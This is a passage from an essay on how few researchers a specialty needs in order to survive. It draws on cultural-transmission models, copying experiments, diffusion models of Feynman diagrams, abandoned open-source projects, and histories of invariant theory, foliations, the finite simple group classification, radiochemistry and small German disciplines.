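The other main objection is to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues cite field studies in which people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if everyone copies a parent, or if everyone copies the most common behaviour.

Henrich and colleagues answer that people usually learn from their parents first and turn to others later, if they see someone much better. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, most people say they learned their skills from a parent, but boys also learn from great elephant hunters. The 2004 article had already covered such a mixture. If a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, skill changes at p times the original rate and the threshold stays the same.

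That result depends on the generous assumption that people who copy a parent lose no skill on average, which is why the formula gives no change when p is zero. If they instead lose as much as people who copy an expert, the best members of the next generation will come mostly from those who copied the expert. The population then still needs about 11 people copying the expert for a skill with a ratio of 3, or roughly 20 people in total if only half of all learners copy the expert.

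Researchers also disagree about what makes a skill hard. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less if complexity means that a tool's parts depend on each other. Henrich and colleagues point out that population size matters again in the same model when learners copy the best person. Both sides therefore agree that whom people copy matters a great deal.

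### What happens in the laboratory

Derex and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which groups of people made virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Every group was shown how to make a simple tool that earned a small reward and a complex one that earned a larger reward. According to Henrich and colleagues, small groups were much more likely than large ones to fall back on the simple tool and lose the ability to make the complex one.

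Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) had each generation of participants learn a skill from the one before. Some participants could learn from one predecessor and others from five. In the first experiment, participants had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Over ten generations, performance improved steadily when participants had five predecessors and did not improve when they had one.

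The second experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots, so it tests more directly than the first whether a community can keep a skill it already has. Skill declined in both kinds of chain, but faster in those with one predecessor than in those with five. The decline with five is unsurprising, because by Henrich's formula five people are too few to maintain any skill with a ratio above about 2.2.

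Caldwell and Millen (2010) found no benefit of size. Their participants made paper planes after looking at the planes of one, two or three predecessors, and the number of predecessors made no difference to how far the new planes flew. However, everyone had the same total viewing time, so people with three planes to study had less time for each.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, repeated the test with 543 students and gave them equal time for each plane. Some participants saw the planes of one, two or four predecessors, while others worked alone and made eight planes in a row.

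| Condition | Change in average flight distance over eight generations or attempts |
|---|---|
| Working alone | +1.38 m |
| One predecessor | +1.21 m |
| Two predecessors | +0.22 m |
| Four predecessors | −0.23 m |

The larger groups had the advantages that Henrich's model predicts. Their planes varied more, and their best plane in the first generation flew further. Participants in every condition also tended to copy good planes more closely than bad ones. But the more planes they saw, the less closely they copied any of them. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to remember at once. The planes in larger groups also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

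Fay and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to whether participants could ignore poor work. Derex's participants chose one person's work to look at, and Muthukrishna's could see everyone's score and tended to copy the best. Participants in the paper plane experiments had to look at every plane, including the bad ones. The psychologist Martens suggested that larger groups would have improved if participants could have favoured prestigious people as models. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) call this plausible but say it needs more evidence.

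Together, these experiments suggest that having more people to learn from helps when learners can tell who is good and concentrate on them. They provide little evidence about particular thresholds. In three of the four, learners had between one and five people to copy, so those three can't show whether a hard skill needs 30.

More recently, *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* supports the assumption that copying loses something each time. Participants copied knots along chains of people, and errors built up from one person to the next. They tied the figure eight more accurately than the sheet bend. Participants' performance did not depend on their place in the chain, which fits the model's assumption that each generation loses a similar amount.

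Henrich and colleagues also describe evidence from outside the laboratory, a study by Bell (2015) of women in Tonga learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. Bell estimated α and β from their work and found that a loss of skill was quite plausible if the instructors weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique once before, after contact with Europeans, and began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

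### Does the model fit researchers?

Research students usually learn from a supervisor, and they cannot measure supervisors' skill directly when choosing one. They can look at publications, but these also reflect funding, collaborators and luck. In a community with two supervisors, students have hardly any choice, and the better supervisor may have no vacancies.

Who goes on to teach may matter more. Suppose a community trains 15 people in a skill with a ratio of 3, and three of them become its next supervisors. If the three include the best of the 15, and that person trains all the newcomers, the skill rises by about 0.3 a generation. If the three are chosen at random, the best of them is likely to be much less skilled than the best of the 15, and the skill falls by about 1.3 a generation even if that person trains all the newcomers. If the best trainees leave for better-paid work, it falls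 faster. A community can therefore have a replacement number of 1 and still lose skill because of who leaves.

The model is too pessimistic about communities that keep written records. It lets learners copy only the previous generation, so once everyone has got worse, nobody can return to the old standard. Researchers can go back to a paper from 40 years ago, as the Tongan weavers went back to the museum. A newcomer can learn what result to expect even from a paper that leaves out the tacit knowledge behind a measurement, and if they keep getting a different result, they know something is wrong. Detailed protocols, shared code and recordings of people at work should reduce α, though only for the parts of a skill they capture.

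A student can also learn different skills from different people, which may greatly reduce the number of people needed to keep a method. A method with a ratio of 6 needs 227 people if everyone must learn all of it from one expert. If it consists of two separate skills with a ratio of 3 each, a community of about 11 could keep both. The paper plane results are a reason not to show a beginner four ways of doing the same thing at once, but that problem doesn't arise when a student learns measurement from one person and analysis from another.

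A small community does not have to keep all its skills by itself. Henrich's N includes anyone learners meet often enough to copy, whichever group they belong to. A community of eight may use statistics and programming that thousands of other people also know, and those skills are in no danger. Only the skills nobody else practises depend on the eight. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that groups in a computer task produced the most complex objects when they were large and only partly connected. This suggests that a community can benefit from regular contact with its neighbours without merging with them.

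The greatest difference is that researchers can improve on what they copy. In the model, if α is below 0.577β, the average learner does better than the teacher, and skill rises however small the population. Henrich thinks this is rare for traditional crafts, because people made the easy improvements long ago. But researchers spend years practising full time, and Vaesen and colleagues point out that people can make up for the loss of gifted colleagues by practising more. In the paper plane experiment, people who worked alone improved about as much as the chains with one predecessor, although they had eight attempts each and people in the chains had only one.

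Practice helps most when people can see their mistakes. Someone who folds a paper plane badly finds out when they throw it, and a programmer whose code fails a test can try again the same afternoon. A small community can probably keep skills like these for as long as it has members. Feedback is much slower for someone deciding whether an odd result is an error or a discovery, or whether a problem is worth five years of work. A newcomer can be worse at these judgments than the teacher was without anyone noticing, particularly after the teacher has retired. Henrich's model fits these research skills best, but without measurements of α and β for them, nobody can use it to work out whether a community needs 11 people, 31 or several hundred.

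## How small were research communities that lasted?

Historical cases offer another way to look for a minimum size. In *Coherent social groups in scientific change* (*Science*, 1972), Griffith and Mullins argued that small, close-knit groups can bring about major changes in a discipline. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins had already studied the phage group, whose members worked on viruses that infect bacteria and helped to found molecular biology. He used the group's history to develop a general four-stage account of how specialties form, and in 1973 he applied it to theories in American sociology. Harvey (2012) describes the stages in *Social Research Glossary*.

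| Stage | Who belongs | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two or more established scientists | See a problem in the same new way, but may not be in touch |
| Network | Pairs and groups of three | Discuss their work regularly and begin to take students |
| Cluster | Usually three or more PhDs with some graduate students, at one or a few institutions | Work on shared problems and think of themselves as a group |
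| Specialty | Researchers at many institutions | Recruit and train newcomers in a regular way |

A research community can therefore begin with two or three people, but two or three may not be enough to keep it going. Mullins thought most groups never have any effect on their science. Even a cluster is fragile, because its members change quickly and it depends on personal contacts. He noted that only a few scientists in a field ever have graduate students, so a cluster of three PhDs may contain only one supervisor.

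To get further, a group needed an early research success, an agreed programme, someone to organise it, money, and a place to train students. Mullins didn't try to explain why some groups got these things and others didn't. Harvey adds that, besides the phage group, Mullins supported his general account with only a few unsystematic examples.

### Competition for followers

A community may also fail to find successors because its rivals attract them. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), the sociologist Randall Collins traced chains of teachers and pupils among philosophers. He found that about three to six schools of thought at a time reproduce themselves for more than one or two generations, a pattern he calls the law of small numbers.

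The number of schools has a lower limit because thinkers develop their ideas by arguing with rivals. In *On the acrimoniousness of intellectual disputes*, Collins associates the dominance of a single position with stagnation. The number also has an upper limit because people can pay attention to only a few positions at once. According to Collins, when more than six schools flourish together, several fail to recruit followers and die out in the next generation.

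The law limits how many schools can last, but it does not give the number of people each one needs. Suppose ten schools of equal size compete for students in a field that has room for six. Four will end, although they are no smaller than the others. If one of the four recruits more members, it may survive at the expense of another. The replacement number can therefore fall below 1 even in a school with excellent teachers. It is less clear how far this applies to a specialised technique, whose practitioners may not need to win a general argument to attract students.

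### Modelling ideas as infections

Luís Bettencourt, David Kaiser and their co-authors have tried to measure how small communities grow. They began with the physicists who used Feynman diagrams, drawings that help organise long calculations about interacting particles. Richard Feynman introduced the diagrams in the late 1940s, and Freeman Dyson showed how to use them systematically.

In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) counted the authors who used the diagrams by going page by page through the main physics journal of the United States and of Japan from 1949 to 1954, and of the Soviet Union from 1952 to 1959. Kaiser also used letters, lecture notes and interviews to work out who had learned from whom.

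The model that fitted best divides physicists into four classes. Susceptibles could learn the diagrams but have not met them yet, incubators are learning them, adopters use them in published work, and sceptics reject them. Four equations give the change in each class per year:

- The number of susceptibles rises as new people enter the field. It falls as susceptibles meet adopters or sceptics, or leave.
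- The number of incubators rises when susceptibles start learning, and falls when incubators become adopters or leave.
- The number of adopters rises when incubators finish learning, which happens sooner if they keep meeting adopters. A few susceptibles adopt the diagrams at once. The number falls when adopters stop using them.
- The number of sceptics rises when they persuade susceptibles, and falls when sceptics leave.

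The number of susceptibles who respond to adopters each year is the contact rate times the number of susceptibles times adopters' share of the whole population. If the contact rate is 0.5, there are 100 susceptibles, and one in ten physicists is an adopter, then five susceptibles a year would start learning the diagrams or adopt them.

The table gives the average estimates from the solutions that fitted the data well.

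| Estimate | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rate per year | 0.50 | 2.34 | 1.73 |
| New susceptibles per year | 48 | 12 | 18 |
| Incubators at the start | 25 | 15 | 3 |
| Adopters at the start | close to 0 | close to 0 | 1 |
| Years an adopter keeps using the diagrams | 31 | 28 | 14 |
| Basic reproductive number (R₀) | 15 | 65 | 25 |

By these estimates, the Soviet community began with about four people who used the diagrams or were learning to. But it had a steady supply of possible recruits, because the Soviet Union was expanding physics about as fast as the United States was. A group of four in a shrinking discipline would have had far worse prospects.

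R₀ is the number of people each adopter would win over if potential recruits never ran out. A high R₀ is much easier to reach than a high replacement number, because R₀ also counts people who publish with the diagrams but never teach them.

The estimates of R₀ are also uncertain. They are high mainly because people in the model use the diagrams for decades, which six years of American data can't establish. Bettencourt and colleagues set an upper limit of 40 years, and the best fit to the American data reached that limit. If adopters used the diagrams for five years and the other American estimates stayed the same, R₀ would be only about 2. Simpler versions of the model put the American figure at 7 or 23. The ranking of the countries is more believable than the values, because Japan has the highest R₀ in every version.

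The evidence on personal training is stronger because it comes mostly from Kaiser's historical work. More than 80 per cent of the early adopters in each country were graduate students or postdocs when they first used the diagrams. Nearly all had met other users repeatedly beforehand. There is only one known case of a few physicists learning the method well enough from articles or textbooks alone. Soviet physicists adopted it at a rate comparable to that in the other countries only after 1955, when they could again spend long periods with foreign colleagues.

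The diagrams also stayed in use after their inventors turned to other work. By 1953 Feynman was working almost entirely on superfluidity, the frictionless flow of very cold liquids, and Dyson changed subject that year. By then many others could teach the method, and some of Feynman's students kept using it.

### Six more fields

In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues fitted a similar model to six other fields. They replaced the sceptics with a class of people who had stopped publishing on the topic. In this version, R₀ is the contact rate multiplied by the number of years someone remains active.

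| Field | Contact rate per year | Recruitment per year | Years of training | Years active | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 13.4 | 7% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.5 | 159 people | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.7 | 469 people | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.5 | 138 people | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.0 | 4% | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | 3.8 | 103% from 1990 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

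The recruitment figures for the last two fields are doubtful, because the article's text puts both at 40 to 50 per cent. The two purely theoretical fields have the highest contact rates. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that a pencil-and-paper technique is easier to pass on than the ability to run a laboratory.

In most of these fields, the model fitted well without any extra effect from meeting adopters during training. That seems to contradict the history of Feynman diagrams. Bettencourt and colleagues say that repeated contact may not have been essential, or that the model may not capture it properly. The second seems more likely, because a curve of author numbers contains little information about how people learned.

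Every R₀ is above 1, as expected, because all six fields had attracted many authors. Quantum computing is the most useful case for small communities because it grew very slowly for more than 20 years before its growth sped up. A topic can evidently stay small for a long time and still grow quickly later, at least if people in larger neighbouring fields can take it up.

Another possible threshold is the size at which a field's separate groups of co-authors join into one network. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, followed eight fields from their beginnings to maturity. They found that the number of co-authorship links usually grew faster than the number of authors, until chains of joint papers connected nearly all the authors in a field.

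In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) estimated how many authors each of nine fields had when this happened. The estimates ranged from 18 for bird flu to 6,285 for sustainability science, with 114 for cosmological inflation and 171 for quantum computing. In quantum computing, doubling the number of authors multiplied the number of links by about 2.3. In cold fusion, which they had studied earlier, links grew only in proportion to authors.

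Joining up shows that people are working together, but a field can survive without it. Quantum computing lasted for years before it joined up. The numbers are also hard to compare between fields, because biomedical papers often have many authors, so two or three papers could connect 18 people. Around the time a field joined up, its network was a string of tight groups with only a few people linking each to the next. Losing one of these people could probably have split the network again.

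### The groups that left no history

Most of this evidence comes from communities that succeeded, which makes small beginnings look safer than they were. Suppose that 100 communities start with five members and ten of them last, while another 100 start with 20 members and 50 last. A historian who studies only the 60 that lasted will find ten that started with five members, and may conclude that five is enough without seeing the 90 that started with five and failed.

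Failed groups are hard to include because a group that ended early usually left only a few papers, no famous students and nobody to write its history. The phage group and Feynman's circle attracted historians because of what they later achieved. *fuller on collins* makes a related complaint about Collins's study of philosophers, calling its method "a mere mirror" in which the schools that won appear to have deserved to win. Collins does mention schools that died out, but he can count only those that left some trace.

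To estimate the chance of survival, researchers need to identify groups before they know which ones will last. Publication archives and software repositories make this easier because they also record people whose projects soon ended.

### Stable small groups and changing large ones

In *Quantifying social group evolution*, Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007) followed groups of co-authors through 142 months of condensed matter physics papers by more than 30,000 authors. They also followed groups of people who phoned each other, using a year of records from more than four million customers. They used a computer program to find clusters of people with many links between them and match the clusters from one period to the next.

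For each group they measured how stable the membership was by dividing the number of people present in both of two successive periods by the number present in at least one. If a group of five replaces one person, four of the six people were present both times, so the score is 0.67. A group that never changes scores 1.

Small groups lasted longest when their membership hardly changed, and large groups when it kept changing. This was true in both the physics paper data and the phone call data. One small group of physicists held together for 52 months around the same three people, while another small group with high turnover lasted nine months. A large group with stable membership broke up after four months.

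Palla and colleagues think that a small group depends on a few strong relationships, while a large one can continue after all its original members have left, as a school does. Part of the difference may come from the method. The program detects a group only if enough of its members are closely linked, so a small group that loses one or two people can disappear from the data while the rest go on working.

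The study reports average lifetimes, not the share of groups that survived, and it excludes groups that still existed at the end of the data, which removes some of the longest-lasting ones. The longest lifetime it could record is just under 12 years, so it can't show whether groups survive a change of generation. Keeping the same three people together may be the best way for a small group to get through the next four years, but it leaves no one to succeed them when they retire.

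People with more of their links outside a group were more likely to leave it. But groups of physicists lasted longest with a moderate amount of outside collaboration, so cutting members off from other work would probably not help a group last.

### When everyone who knows the code leaves

Open-source software offers a more direct test of what happens when a small community loses its experts. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They estimated each project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble. The truck factor was one in 57 per cent of projects and two in another 25 per cent.

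A developer counted as gone if the project had continued for at least a year after that person's last contribution. By this test, 315 projects (16 per cent) had at some point lost all their main developers. Of these, 128 (41 per cent) recovered because someone new took on a main role. In 86 per cent of the recoveries, a single new developer was enough.

Having more main developers protected projects less than one might expect. About two-thirds of the losses were in projects that depended on one person, which implies that roughly 19 per cent of these projects lost that person, while 13 per cent of the rest lost all their main developers. If two developers each had an independent 19 per cent chance of leaving, both would leave less than 4 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because a project's truck factor changes over time, but it suggests that developers often leave for shared reasons.

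One project, the Point Cloud Library, had six main developers and had lost them all by June 2015. The non-profit organisation that had supported it had a website and social media accounts, which had been inactive since 2014. A single event seems to have affected all six developers, though Avelino and colleagues don't establish that they left because of money.

The 41 per cent is probably too high for open-source projects in general. Avelino and colleagues started with the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages and removed those labelled unmaintained. An obscure project is less likely to find a rescuer. Some developers they counted as gone may also have come back. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites a study of 18 projects in which developers who abandoned a project had a 35 to 55 per cent chance of returning.

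Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over abandoned projects. Most knew the project was at risk when they began to contribute, and their main reason for helping was that they used the software themselves. The main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code.

If people outside a research community rely on its method, someone may rescue it in the same way. But a new software maintainer can study the complete code and run it to test changes. Almost nobody learned Feynman diagrams from publications alone in the early years, so a research community that has lost all its supervisors may be much harder to revive, even if someone wants to take over.

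## Why have some research communities died out?

Most research communities that die out leave little record, but a few were prominent enough that historians or former members wrote down what happened. In some, students lost interest in the problem. In others, the people who knew the methods had jobs where they trained no one, or universities had almost stopped training the specialists employers wanted. Funding also mattered, but a grant would not have brought back students who thought the interesting work was finished.

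### The last invariant theorists

Invariant theory was a busy branch of algebra in the second half of the nineteenth century. It deals with invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when the variables in a polynomial change in certain ways. For ax² + bxy + cy², one invariant is b² − 4ac. It equals 1 for x² + 5xy + 6y². Replacing x with x + y turns this polynomial into x² + 7xy + 12y², and b² − 4ac still equals 1. Specialists tried to find all the invariants of more complicated polynomials, which could take many pages of calculation.

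In 1890 David Hilbert proved that a finite list of invariants is always enough to generate the rest. His proof gave no practical way to find the list, and some people went on publishing about invariants for decades, though mathematicians often say that the proof ended the subject by settling its main question.

The sociologist Charles Fisher doubted that a proof could end a theory by itself. He wrote about invariant theory in *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (Fisher, 1966). For *The Last Invariant Theorists* (Fisher, 1967), he collected the biographies of British, American and German specialists and looked at whom they had taught. He pointed out that mathematicians disagree about whether a theory is unimportant or too computational, and that the argument ends only when one side disappears.

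Fisher compares invariant theory with mathematical logic, where Hilbert wanted to prove that mathematics is complete and free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed that this was impossible, which removed Hilbert's main reason for the work. But Hilbert and others continued to work on logic because it had many other questions to answer. A field can therefore survive the loss of its central problem, as long as enough people want to work on its other questions.

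Several of the British specialists were badly placed to train such people. Arthur Cayley practised law for 14 years before he became a professor at Cambridge in 1863. Percy MacMahon was an army officer, George Salmon turned to theology, and Alfred Young spent much of his life as a country clergyman.

The American and German invariant theorists had students, but few of them went on to teach the subject. James Joseph Sylvester brought it to Johns Hopkins University in 1876 but left for Oxford seven years later, and his colleague Fabian Franklin became a journalist. At Chicago, Leonard Dickson supervised more than 60 doctorates, mostly on other topics in algebra and number theory. In Germany, Paul Gordan taught Emmy Noether, who wrote her thesis on invariants in 1907 but later moved away from the subject and helped create modern abstract algebra.

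The replacement number was therefore low in some places because supervisors trained almost nobody, and in others because they trained plenty of people who left the specialty. Biographies can't show why students chose other topics, and Hilbert's result may have been one reason. The lack of successors and the loss of interest probably reinforced each other.

Fisher also suggests why the same number of people might sustain a specialty in one discipline but not in another. When a physics professor retires, the successor is likely to work on something similar, whereas in mathematics the successor may have completely different interests. A few physicists can therefore form a more cohesive community than a few mathematicians.

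Invariant theory came back in a different form. Fisher's first study describes how mathematicians were using it in the 1960s, and in 1965 David Mumford published *Geometric Invariant Theory*, which used Hilbert's ideas to study geometry. Mumford could start from the published papers, without an unbroken line of teachers, because a written proof contains more of what a successor needs than most laboratory reports do.

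### How mathematicians abandoned foliations

A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together smoothly, like the pages of a closed book. In the early 1970s, foliations attracted mathematicians from dynamical systems and several branches of geometry. William Thurston took up the subject as a graduate student and soon proved some dramatic theorems, including one establishing which spaces can have a foliation.

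Within a couple of years, mathematicians began leaving the study of foliations in large numbers. Thurston (1994) recalls in *On proof and progress in mathematics* hearing that they were advising each other not to go into the field because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped choosing it, and he soon moved to other topics too.

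Thurston thought that many interesting questions about foliations remained, and that mathematicians could probably have answered them. He had asked for more work in the introduction to the 1976 paper that supposedly finished the subject. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he particularly wanted others to use his predecessors' geometrical methods, because his own method made the resulting foliations hard to picture.

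Later work supports him. Gaël Meigniez recently returned to Thurston's ideas and obtained unexpected results. One is that Novikov's well-known 1965 theorem about foliations of three-dimensional spaces has no counterpart in higher dimensions. The subject evidently still had questions worth asking some 40 years after most people had left it.

Thurston gives two explanations for the exodus from foliation theory. The first is that his papers were too hard to learn from. The field was young and had no standard background, so he used whatever he had picked up from other mathematicians and wrote down mainly his conclusions. He also made remarks that mystified most readers, such as one about the "helical wobble" of a foliation. Students entering the field had to work out much of what its members took for granted.

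The second explanation is that Thurston left too little for others to do. He had assumed that mathematicians wanted answers, but came to think that they wanted to understand things for themselves and also needed credit for theorems to advance their careers. A student choosing a thesis topic had good reason to avoid competing with someone who might solve the problem first.

Once people started leaving foliations, the advice to stay away became more sensible. Thurston observes that most mathematicians don't like to be lonely and find it hard to stay excited about a subject without colleagues who share their enthusiasm. Each departure therefore made the field less attractive to those who remained. By 1994 he thought that few mathematicians understood anything close to the state of the art of the 1970s, although parts of the theory were thriving. Thurston's arrival in the field seems to have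 driven newcomers away, whereas in the life sciences newcomers often enter a field after an eminent scientist in it dies.

William Thurston behaved differently when he turned from foliations to three-dimensional spaces and their connection with hyperbolic geometry. He wrote notes for his graduate course and sent them out every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many recipients ran seminars on the notes, and some told him they had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his main proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and the reverse was true of other parts.

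He therefore spent most of his time teaching people the background and was slow to publish everything he could prove. This left others room to find their own proofs and get credit for them. By his account, quite a few mathematicians gained a working understanding of the subject, and it flourished.

The comparison is useful but doesn't prove that Thurston's change of approach made the difference. Three-dimensional geometry may have offered better problems, and he was more famous by then. He doesn't say how many people worked in either field, and he was describing the first episode almost 20 years later. Still, a shortage of researchers is unlikely to have started the decline of foliation theory, since people began leaving when the subject was at its most popular.

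### The proof that four people understood

The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups finished what they set out to do, then had trouble finding people to look after the classification. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all other finite groups. The classification theorem places each finite simple group in one of three regular families or among 26 exceptions.

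The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is probably the longest in mathematics. *Big mathematics*, an article in EMS Magazine (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026), cites an estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 pages in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, with nearly all of the articles published between 1950 and the early 1980s. Far fewer people were central to the work. A study of who wrote to and worked with whom, in *Report on a Talk on the Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (Schievelbusch, 2025), treats twenty mathematicians as the core.

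The community grew with the help of long meetings and generous funding. Several of its leading members spent 1960–61 together in Chicago. The US Air Force paid $133,500 (about $1.3 million today) for another special year at Princeton in 1968–69. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein presented a plan that divided the remaining work into cases. Young mathematicians could then choose a case without mastering the whole project, and Gorenstein kept track of what was left. Remmert and Waldecker think the theorem might have taken decades longer without the money or without Gorenstein, though they don't claim it would have been impossible.

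By 1976 many of those working on the problem felt that it was nearly solved, and one of them, Jon Alperin, wrote to a colleague that "the ball game is over". But the proof had a major gap until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing part.

In 2015 Scientific American reported that Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon might be the only people alive who understood the proof. They were between 66 and 71 years old, and Smith worried that they could die, retire or forget.

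The 100 people each contributed something, while the four understood how the whole proof fitted together, which few people had ever done, so these figures don't show that the community shrank. Solomon doubted that anyone had read every page. Research on finite groups was still healthy, but the community was in danger of losing the ability to understand the whole proof. *Finite Groups, Fusion Systems and Applications* (Capdeboscq, Henke and Liebeck, 2025) reports that a 2025 workshop in Germany had 52 participants and that young speakers gave almost half the talks.

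The main obstacle to passing on that skill was lack of interest. Many younger mathematicians regarded the proof as finished and preferred to work on something new. They could still use the theorem, which Solomon said most people treat as a "black box". Quanta Magazine's *After 20 Years, Math Couple Solves Major Group Theory Problem* describes a conjecture from the 1970s whose next major advance depended on the classification. Programmers who take over abandoned software often do so because they need it to keep working, but people who use a theorem need only its statement to be true, so they have much less reason to help maintain the proof.

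### A second proof, forty years in the making

Gorenstein saw the danger early, and in 1982 he and Lyons persuaded Solomon to help them write a new proof that would set out the whole argument in one place, in perhaps 3,000 or 4,000 pages. Gorenstein died ten years later, and he was still discussing the proof with Lyons the day before.

| Year | State of the second proof |
|---|---|
| 1994 | First volume published |
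| 2005 | Sixth volume published |
| 2015 | Seventh volume almost finished, with 10 or 11 expected in all |
| 2019 | Eight volumes published and at least three in progress |
| 2023 | Tenth volume published |
| 2025 | Proof of a very hard remaining case announced, to fill two of the final volumes |

The 2019 figures come from *Update on GLS* (Lyons and Solomon, 2019), which also lists three new collaborators on the unfinished volumes. One of them, Inna Capdeboscq, is an example of how the group found successors. She fell in love with group theory in a class taught by Solomon, who later asked her to help with some missing pieces of the sixth volume. She co-wrote *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10* (Capdeboscq, Lyons and Solomon, 2023), a 570-page book that completes the treatment of a class of groups including 11 of the 26 exceptions.

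In March 2025 Gernot Stroth announced that he had solved the uniqueness case, in a proof of about 900 pages. Capdeboscq, Henke and Liebeck say the whole project is nearly complete. If Stroth's work fills two volumes, the series will have at least twelve, slightly more than Solomon expected in 2015.

The finished books will make the proof much easier to learn, but new research may give people the best reason to read them. Other mathematicians are working on a different proof of a large part of the theorem, and their work leads into the study of fusion systems, which began in topology and in a branch of algebra called modular representation theory. Students who work on fusion systems will learn some of the old techniques while proving new theorems, so they can earn credit more easily than by rewriting what their teachers have already proved.

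### Can computers replace people who understand a proof?

Mathematicians can also write a proof in a programming language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. This is especially useful when a topic has very few experts. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Peter Scholze asked specialists in this kind of checking to verify one of his proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough. They confirmed it about six months later.

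Work on formalizing the classification of finite simple groups has begun with an early milestone, a 1963 theorem which implies that every finite simple group, apart from the simplest kind, has an even number of elements. Reservoir, a directory of Lean projects, includes a formal proof of the theorem that has had no gaps since August 2026. The last gap was a special case of another theorem, which all the source textbooks used without proving. To fill it, the project had to build up a separate theory from another book. A newcomer learning the subject without a teacher might have got stuck in the same place.

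*Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (Testa, 2026) describes a formal proof of the whole classification as still a future goal. One participant in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2024) thought that the proof was too long for people to formalise, but that AI might soon manage it.

Checking a proof is different from understanding it, as a recent result in mathematical physics shows. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI model had solved the first part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists confirmed that the formal version of the proof, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary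 language.

The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious fatal flaw, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. This is one expert's guess, and ten people of Balaban's ability are hard to find for any problem. But if Witten is right, the programme stalled for about 30 years because too few people were able and willing to pursue it. Balaban's methods remained usable because he had published them. The formal proof now guarantees the result, but anyone who wants to extend it will still have to learn how it works.

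### Jobs without enough students

Outside mathematics, a specialty can run short of people even when employers want them. Radiochemists study and handle radioactive substances. In 2012 the US National Academies report *Assuring a Future U.S.-Based Nuclear and Radiochemistry Expertise* found no part of the field in which demand was likely to fall. Hospitals needed radiochemists for nuclear medicine, and the government needed them to maintain weapons and deal with waste. But much of the workforce was nearing retirement, and the number of students entering the field had fallen sharply over several decades.

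More jobs for radiochemists would not necessarily have helped the field, because a radiochemist who takes a post in a hospital or a weapons laboratory may do valuable work for 30 years without supervising a doctoral student. If such jobs are more attractive than university posts, strong demand can lower the replacement number by drawing away future supervisors. The National Academies therefore called for more teaching and research capacity in universities, as well as on-the-job training.

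Taxonomists, who describe and classify living things, usually specialise in one kind of organism, so a country can employ plenty of them and still have nobody who can identify its mites. In 2008 a House of Lords committee called the state of British taxonomy unsatisfactory and thought that the study of fungi had reached crisis point. Counting a country's taxonomists won't reveal such a shortage, because a new expert on beetles can't replace a retired expert on fungi. Skilled amateurs do some of the work in taxonomy, which gives it an advantage over radiochemistry. They can keep up expertise without a university post, though they may find it harder to train successors.

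### Small disciplines that last

Case histories of decline should be compared with communities that were just as small and survived. Germany is a good place to find them because the Arbeitsstelle Kleine Fächer, an office at the University of Mainz, keeps a register of the country's small disciplines. A discipline generally counts as small if no university has more than three permanent professorships in it. Egyptology and papyrology are typical examples. The limit applies to each university separately, so a discipline taught at 20 universities could have 60 professors and still count as small.

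Sorbian studies, the study of the language and culture of a Slavic minority in eastern Germany, is at the lower extreme. It has a single professorship, at Leipzig, where the university has had an institute for the subject since 1951. By the branching calculation, a community with one supervisor who leaves an average of one successor has a 63 per cent chance of dying out within three generations, but this assumes that nobody intervenes. Saxony is committed to protecting the Sorbian language, schools need people to teach it, and Leipzig trains them, so the university has a strong reason to look for a successor when the professor leaves.

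A named chair gives a discipline protection that invariant theory never had. A university that advertises a chair in Egyptology will appoint an Egyptologist, perhaps from abroad, even if the last professor trained nobody. But when an invariant theorist leaves a chair in mathematics, the university can appoint a specialist in probability with little effect on the department. However, a university can also close a named chair to save money. If the discipline has only one or two other chairs, a single administrator's decision may do as much damage as decades of poor recruitment.

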